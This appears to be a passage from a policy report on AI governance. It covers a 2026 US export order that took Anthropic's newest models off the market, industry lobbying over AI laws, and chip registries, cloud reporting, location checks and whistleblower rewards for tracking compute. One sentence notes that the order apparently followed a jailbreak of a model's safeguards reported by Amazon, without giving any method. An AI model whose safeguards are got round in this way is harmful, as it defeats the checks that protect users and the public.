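The US government's clearest use of power over an AI developer took effect immediately and didn't rely on any AI law. An export-control order of 12 June 2026 barred only foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. But the company withdrew the two most advanced ones from all users until 1 July, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

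Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the order apparently came after Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had run no formal test and set no threshold in advance. Transformer calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says the administration's bad relationship with Anthropic made the administration's motive hard to judge. RANE reports that two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed the limited release of GPT-5.6.

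Both companies complied within days, although even a few weeks' delay is expensive for a frontier developer. Deterrence theory predicts this when detection is certain and the possible losses are large. A company can't secretly sell a model to millions of people. Its executives, staff and data centres are mostly within reach of American authorities, and moving them abroad would take far longer than complying.

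The government may not need solid legal authority to oversee AI developers, because a court can block a permit system only if somebody challenges it. Just Security predicted that courts would quickly block any permit system with no basis in statute, but OpenAI went along with the request. A developer that wants chip export licences and federal contracts has reasons to cooperate even if AI law doesn't require it.

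The government can use this power only on models it knows about. The order concerned models that Anthropic had already released, and it would not have affected a model known only to Anthropic's staff. The administration's later framework also leaves out open models, which anyone can download, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted there, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models like Kimi K3. An American developer could also escape the framework by publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer would give up much of its income from the model, but the government could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

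The framework is still secret. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a developer could face an EU demand for access that it can't meet without defying the US government. The legal group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the text (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

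Keeping a threshold secret makes one kind of avoidance harder, because a developer can't trim a model to fall just below a threshold it doesn't know. Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold, published or classified, should be only a first screen. Regulators would then test for dangerous capabilities and check whether later training had changed the model.

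### Changing the rules instead of breaking them

Companies have put more visible effort into shaping AI rules than into escaping them. But when a company gets a change it lobbied for, the lobbying may not have caused it, since politicians have their own reasons. The table therefore lists lobbying and policy outcomes separately.

| Rule | What companies wanted | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
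| 2023 US order on reporting large training runs | Some industry groups opposed the duty | President Trump, who had campaigned on repeal, revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports | Nvidia wanted it gone; Anthropic wanted it tightened | The administration dropped it in May 2025 and promised a replacement |
| State AI laws | OpenAI asked for federal relief from them; Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on them | The House passed a ten-year ban; the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 |
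| California's SB 53 | Technology companies lobbied to narrow it | Legislators dropped safety and liability provisions |
| EU duties on high-risk uses of AI | Airbus, Mistral and others asked for a two-year pause that also covered general-purpose models | The EU delayed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months but left those on general-purpose models in place |

The 2023 order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the results of their safety tests, to the Commerce Department. Its repeal ended the only federal duty of this kind. Seventeen months later, developers faced an unpublished system that could take a model off the market, so the companies that welcomed the repeal may have misjudged what would follow. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), the industry had counted heavily on the administration's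 hands-off approach, and by June 2026 some in it longed for regulation like President Biden's.

The end of the AI Diffusion Rule was also only partly a victory for chip sellers. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible replacements, including targeted controls on Southeast Asia and other smuggling hotspots. The November 2026 rule on chip rentals and high-risk countries does roughly that. But Chinese companies could keep renting advanced chips in Malaysia during the 18 months between the end of the old rule and the new one, and such a delay can be worth nearly as much as a repeal to a company whose products last less than a year.

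California is the strongest example of company influence. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. Those audits could have checked whether a developer's risk tiers were accurate, as well as whether it had published them. The companies still did not get everything they wanted. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy opposition, including from eight of California's members of Congress, but a year later he signed SB 53, which makes safety promises binding.

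The EU's delay of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems mostly helps companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and credit. According to Gao, the rules will now apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2028 to those built into regulated products. Frontier developers' main duties under the Act still began on time.

Companies and their executives also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers such as the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The industry therefore has no single position, and nobody has shown how many votes the money changed.

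### How company owners became anonymous again

A rule can disappear in practice while the statute remains law, as happened in American financial regulation. In 2021 Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, aimed mainly at shell companies, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who their beneficial owners were. The Treasury expected more than 32 million companies to report.

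In March 2025, without a repeal by Congress, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from the reporting rule. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, and they could leave out American owners. The change removed more than 99% of the companies the rule had covered.

Small-business groups had fought the rule in court and in Washington, mainly because of the paperwork. Larger companies with real operations were already exempt, so they had little to gain. The administration shared the small businesses' objection and did much more than simplify the form or extend the deadline. People rich enough to hold assets through American shell companies also benefited, even if they hadn't lobbied for the change.

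AI rules have the same weakness wherever an agency decides whom they cover. The European Commission can raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, and the White House can redefine a "covered frontier model" without telling anyone. A frontier developer could let start-ups make the case against a rule, since a complaint about paperwork is more persuasive from a company with 20 employees. But that complaint is a weak argument against most current AI laws, because their compute and revenue thresholds already exempt nearly all start-ups.

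The exemption also makes AI rules harder to enforce, because chip sellers and cloud providers can no longer count on the government to know who owns an American customer.

### Leaders who ask for rules

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay arguing that AI development should slow down so that safety research could catch up. Soares reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea. On 14 September Altman called for federal regulation and an international slowdown treaty that would include China. Nolan and Forlini's report on OpenAI's missing risk tiers came out the same day.

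In November Amodei followed with a plan for binding law that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. In December Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that White House adviser David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves.

The charge is plausible because compliance costs take up a larger share of revenue at smaller companies. If meeting the rules cost $10 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while Brackwater, the fictional developer with $600 million, would spend 1.7%. Rules that require approval before release could also delay a challenger just as it caught up. And there are so few experts that regulators will depend on people with ties to the leading companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer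 and colleagues, is a report on how to implement SB 53. Since finishing their work on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

But most of Amodei's proposals would restrict the leading developers first. A high threshold would exempt Brackwater until it trained a model nearly as large as theirs, and the power to block training would most affect whoever was ahead. Rules can protect incumbents and still reduce the risk of a catastrophe, as licensing does in aviation. Sacks's objection applies better to particular clauses, such as a fixed fee or a testing standard that only one company's methods can meet, than to binding rules in general.

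An executive risks very little by calling for a law that doesn't exist yet. Developers would be more convincing if they backed the provisions they would least want applied to them, such as inspectors they can't choose and fines that grow with revenue, and kept backing them once a bill was close to passing.

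## Engineering studies of counting and locating AI chips

Every rule that counts training compute relies on the developer's own figure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compared the EU, US and British approaches and found that none had an independent technical way to check such figures. Governments relied in much the same way on taxpayers to declare foreign bank accounts until banks began to report them. Chipmakers, cloud companies and the chips themselves could supply similar records for compute. Some of these records already exist, but they mostly show who has chips and where they are, which is less than a regulator needs to know.

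Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. "Currently deployable" means a working version exists, "near-term" means the remaining work is ordinary engineering, and "requires R&D" means nobody has a working prototype. These ratings are rough. When Ansari applied the same scale to monitoring finished models in *Beyond Training*, a second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five.

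### Sales records and a chip registry

A chipmaker knows how many chips it sold and who bought them. Since one company designs most of the restricted chips, a handful of firms could report most of the world's supply. The United States already requires some of this reporting. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter must report the transaction when an American-owned company uses its exemption from the November 2026 licence rule to receive advanced chips in one of the five high-risk countries.

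A sales report identifies only a chip's first buyer. A registry would track the chip after that, much as governments track cars, by recording its serial number, owner and site and requiring owners to report every resale. The authority could then add up each owner's chips and see who could carry out a large training run. It could also exempt anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips. At realistic speeds, 1,000 H100s would need nearly ten months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the exemption would spare most universities and small firms at little risk.

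Sales figures are most useful when chips are missing. Without a count of Megaspeed's imports, nobody would have known to ask about the 50,000 chips that Nvidia couldn't account for.

Neither chipmakers' sales records nor a registry of chip owners needs new technology, but both have gaps. A chipmaker earns money on each sale, so it has less reason than a bank to report a suspicious customer. After the sale, a registry depends on owners to report truthfully, and an owner who has diverted chips has a strong reason to lie. The registry would also lack chips sold before it began, unless their owners came forward, and Chinese-made chips, unless China joined.

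A registry would also be a tempting target, because thieves and foreign armed forces could use it to find a country's most valuable computers. Foreign buyers might not want the US government to have that list, and some could buy Chinese chips instead.

### What cloud companies could report

Cloud companies already keep billing records of which chips each customer used and for how long, along with details of power and network traffic. Ansari rates these records as currently deployable. Like a bank statement, they are written by the service provider rather than the customer, in this case the AI developer.

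Checking who the customer is would take more work, because a provider would have to verify the company's beneficial owner, its key staff and the purpose of the job. Ansari rates this as near-term. The 2023 US executive order required reports on clusters that had fast networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run a reporting system, but President Trump revoked it before anyone had tested how complete or accurate the reports would be.

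Ansari also describes a proposal by Egan and Heim that avoids reading customers' data or code. The provider would count each customer's chip-hours and send a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100. With a warning at 25%, the provider would report a customer after about 1.7 million hours. If a developer divided the run equally between two providers, both would send a warning, and the authority could add the two together. This works only if the authority recognises both customers as the same company, and bank reports often failed at that step.

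Software can also help identify what kind of job is running. In one set of tests, classifiers distinguished AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, using signals such as power draw and network traffic. Even at that accuracy, many alarms will be false if the jobs of interest are rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000 large jobs, 50 of which are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags about 48 of the training runs and about 48 of the other 950 jobs, so half its alarms are false. The tests also used customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are.

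Chip-hour totals reveal fairly little, although they would be useful to a rival. Privacy becomes a much bigger problem if regulators want to monitor finished models, because records of individual requests show what people asked. According to Ansari, 15 of the 20 mechanisms for monitoring models in use have a technical basis in today's commercial products. But their readiness depends on cooperation from the company running the model, which may be the company under suspicion.

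### Meters inside the chip

A developer that owns its data centre has no cloud provider to report on it. A meter inside each chip could fill this gap by counting the chip's operations. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, not to resist tampering.

Ansari reviews several designs for a more secure meter. One would spread 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Together they would need at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Another would put a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure. This design is easier to protect but could slow the chip down, because all the chip's data would have to pass through the guard.

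The mechanism would therefore use little silicon, but nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough new chips are in use. A project that began in April 2026, when the study appeared, would finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then other countries may be making good chips of their own, and Ansari warns that the time when a few manufacturers could impose such a standard is already running out.

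Ansari argues that the meter doesn't have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, since nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. This approach suits a developer that has offices, customers and visiting inspectors, but it is much less useful against a government that controls the building and doesn't let inspectors in.

### Timing a chip's reply

Checking a chip's location is easier than metering its work. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply takes 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow network can also delay the reply from a chip that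 is where it should be, so an authority should treat a late reply as a reason to investigate.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait, or one warehouse from another in the same city.

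The main deployment so far is Nvidia's own. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers who want to monitor their chips' performance. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The tool is free and covers more than 100,000 chips. It combines data that servers send about themselves with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

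Nvidia has some leverage over these customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a report that cloud companies must join the monitoring to qualify as official partners. Nvidia is also appointing a compliance chief who will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

This is progress, but the tool covers fewer chips than Megaspeed alone imported. Nvidia announced the new requirement three days before Huang testified to the Senate. It gave no starting date and can drop the requirement at any time. A smuggler who already has chips in China won't sign up for monitoring.

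Location checks also address only part of the problem. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, every chip is still where its owner said it would be, so location checks need to be combined with customer checks.

### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025 Nvidia opposed building controls into its chips, saying they "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and arguing that hackers would find and use any such feature (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025)). This is a good argument against letting anyone disable chips remotely, since anyone who stole the key could shut down hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. It is a weaker argument against a location check, because a chip can report its location without accepting remote commands to shut down, although any additional mandatory software still gives hackers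 something else to attack.

A public tracking mandate could also hurt trade, because it makes suspicions of backdoors easier to believe. Days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20. Countries friendlier to the United States may share these suspicions.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the proposed chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill that would impose them, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had said to him "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

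Foster wants the bill to pass, so his account isn't neutral, but Nvidia's announcement less than three weeks later makes it easy to believe. A company that requires its customers to use location software can hardly claim that the basic idea is infeasible. Nvidia could still argue that a version able to withstand a determined smuggler is years away, and Ansari's review of secure hardware supports that narrower claim.

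### The Chip Security Act

Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges. Some reports mistake that vote for passage by the full House. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* recorded the committee vote and listed passage by both chambers as pending. Another bill tracker, PRIA's *Chip Security Act*, lists the bill as still in committee.

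The act's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July 2026 the act was expected to be part of the Senate's version (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). House and Senate leaders later agreed to include it along with two other chip measures, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed too (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December the act was therefore likely to become law, but it was not yet law and Congress could still drop it. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have a different chip bill removed from the same annual package.

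The committee's text is also weaker than many descriptions of it. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". But the text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and periodic visits to the buyer's site would count as one. Under an earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), certificates from American companies stating that they still controlled their chips would also have counted. Under either text, the department could satisfy the law without requiring any chip to report its location.

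*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so the owner may have time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the evidence supports the objection. Air in the US was dirtier on days when people knew the monitors would be off, and inspectors in the Supermicro case allegedly saw replica servers. The department could fix much of this without a new law by choosing visits at random and electronically verifying the identity of the chips on site.

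### Watching buildings and power lines

An authority can learn something about a data centre without asking its owner. Satellites can photograph it and detect its heat, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses. Ansari judges that power monitoring can already be used to spot large sites, but not to show what they do.

Suppose each H100 draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. Ten thousand of them use 14 megawatts, and in a month they could reach 10^25 FLOP. An authority that saw a site use 14 megawatts for a month could estimate how much training might have taken place there. The estimate would double if the chips were twice as efficient, and halve if the site had spent half its time answering customers' questions. Climate models and financial simulations use power in similar ways, and no published study shows how often this method would raise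 a false alarm.

Observation therefore works best for the largest runs. Nobody can hide a site that uses several gigawatts, but a 14-megawatt site is hard to distinguish from other large buildings. Observation also can't tell a developer that serves the public from one that uses the same chips to run a secret model internally.

An electricity company is a good choice to report a customer's power use because it gains nothing by understating it. A developer with its own power station would have to report its own use. Satellite images do little harm to trade or privacy because they show only the outside of a building, but detailed power readings would reveal more about a company's business.

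### Are chips easier to track than money?

AI chips are clearly easier to track than money in some ways. A bank can create an account in minutes and move its contents abroad in seconds, whereas only a few companies can make an advanced chip. Frontier training also needs thousands of chips close together and a great deal of electricity. For the next few years, a government that counted chips at the factory and watched the largest data centers would probably know about most places capable of a frontier run.

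The advantage shrinks as chips age and change hands. A chip works just as well after several sales, and no specific party has to report on it, whereas money in a hidden account still has to pass through a bank, which has a continuing duty to report it. A rule about new chips also wouldn't affect existing ones, including those that smugglers have already moved into China.

Money is also simpler to interpret than chips. A tax authority mostly needs to know the amount and the owner, but 10,000 chips with a known owner could be training a dangerous model, serving an old one or designing drugs.

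### Paying insiders to speak

None of these records would show that a developer had left an alarming test result out of its safety report. An insider would have to reveal that, and tax and securities authorities have experience paying whistleblowers.

Bradley Birkenfeld, a former banker at UBS, gave the US government information about the bank's American clients. UBS paid $780 million to settle the case in 2009, and the IRS paid Birkenfeld $104 million in 2012, although he had gone to prison for his own part in the tax evasion. IRS informants often wait about a decade for their money.

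*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where informants can often claim a share of money recovered for the government, and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Protection also matters, because in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their job substantially changed.

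The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million. In fiscal 2024 it received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and made awards to 47 people, according to its report to Congress. An AI regulator with 30 inspectors would need a quick way to sort useful tips from the rest.

California's SB 53 protects AI employees who report certain risks but doesn't pay them. Giving them a share of the fine wouldn't help much, since 30% of $1 million is less than many AI researchers earn in a year. In the EU, 30% of a €600 million fine would be €180 million. California would do better to pay a fixed sum worth several years' salary, even when the disclosure leads to a safety order instead of a fine.

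Protecting and rewarding whistleblowers could have a large effect in small groups. If ten people know about a suppressed test, and these measures raise each person's chance of exposing it from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of them exposes it rises from about 10% to 40%. These percentages are illustrative. Rewards may do less to motivate staff who own valuable shares in their employer.

Rewards suit chip smuggling better, because the penalties are larger and many of the people involved have no loyalty to the buyer. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed such rewards in 2025.

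### The conditions for bank reporting, applied to compute

The table assumes that the United States made each measure compulsory using today's technology, so it leaves out on-chip meters. No measure meets every condition. Bank reporting doesn't meet them all either, but it still cut hidden Danish wealth by about 70%.

The measures would be more useful together, because power readings come from a neutral source but are vague, while cloud records are detailed but leave out developers' own buildings. A site that uses 14 megawatts and appears in neither the cloud reports nor the registry would be an obvious one to inspect.

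| Measure | Reporter gains nothing from a false report | Covers nearly everything | Reporter fears a penalty | Identifies the real owner or user | Authority could follow up every report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank reports (for comparison) | Mostly met | Partly met | Partly met | Mostly met | Not met |
| Chipmakers' sales reports | Not met: they profit from sales | Partly met: no resales or foreign-made chips | Met | Not met: first buyer only | Met |
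| Chip registry | Not met: owners report on themselves | Partly met: older stock missing | Partly met: some owners are abroad | Partly met | Partly met |
| Cloud customer checks and use reports | Partly met: some providers own shares in developers | Not met: developers' own data centres missing | Partly met: some providers are abroad | Partly met | Met |
| Location checks | Partly met: Nvidia runs the main system | Not met: diverted and older chips missing | Met | Not met: location only | Partly met |
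| Satellite images and power readings | Mostly met | Partly met: large sites only | Partly met | Partly met: site owner, not user | Met |
| Protected and rewarded insiders | Partly met: a reward may tempt some to exaggerate | Not met | Met | Met | Partly met: many tips are worthless |
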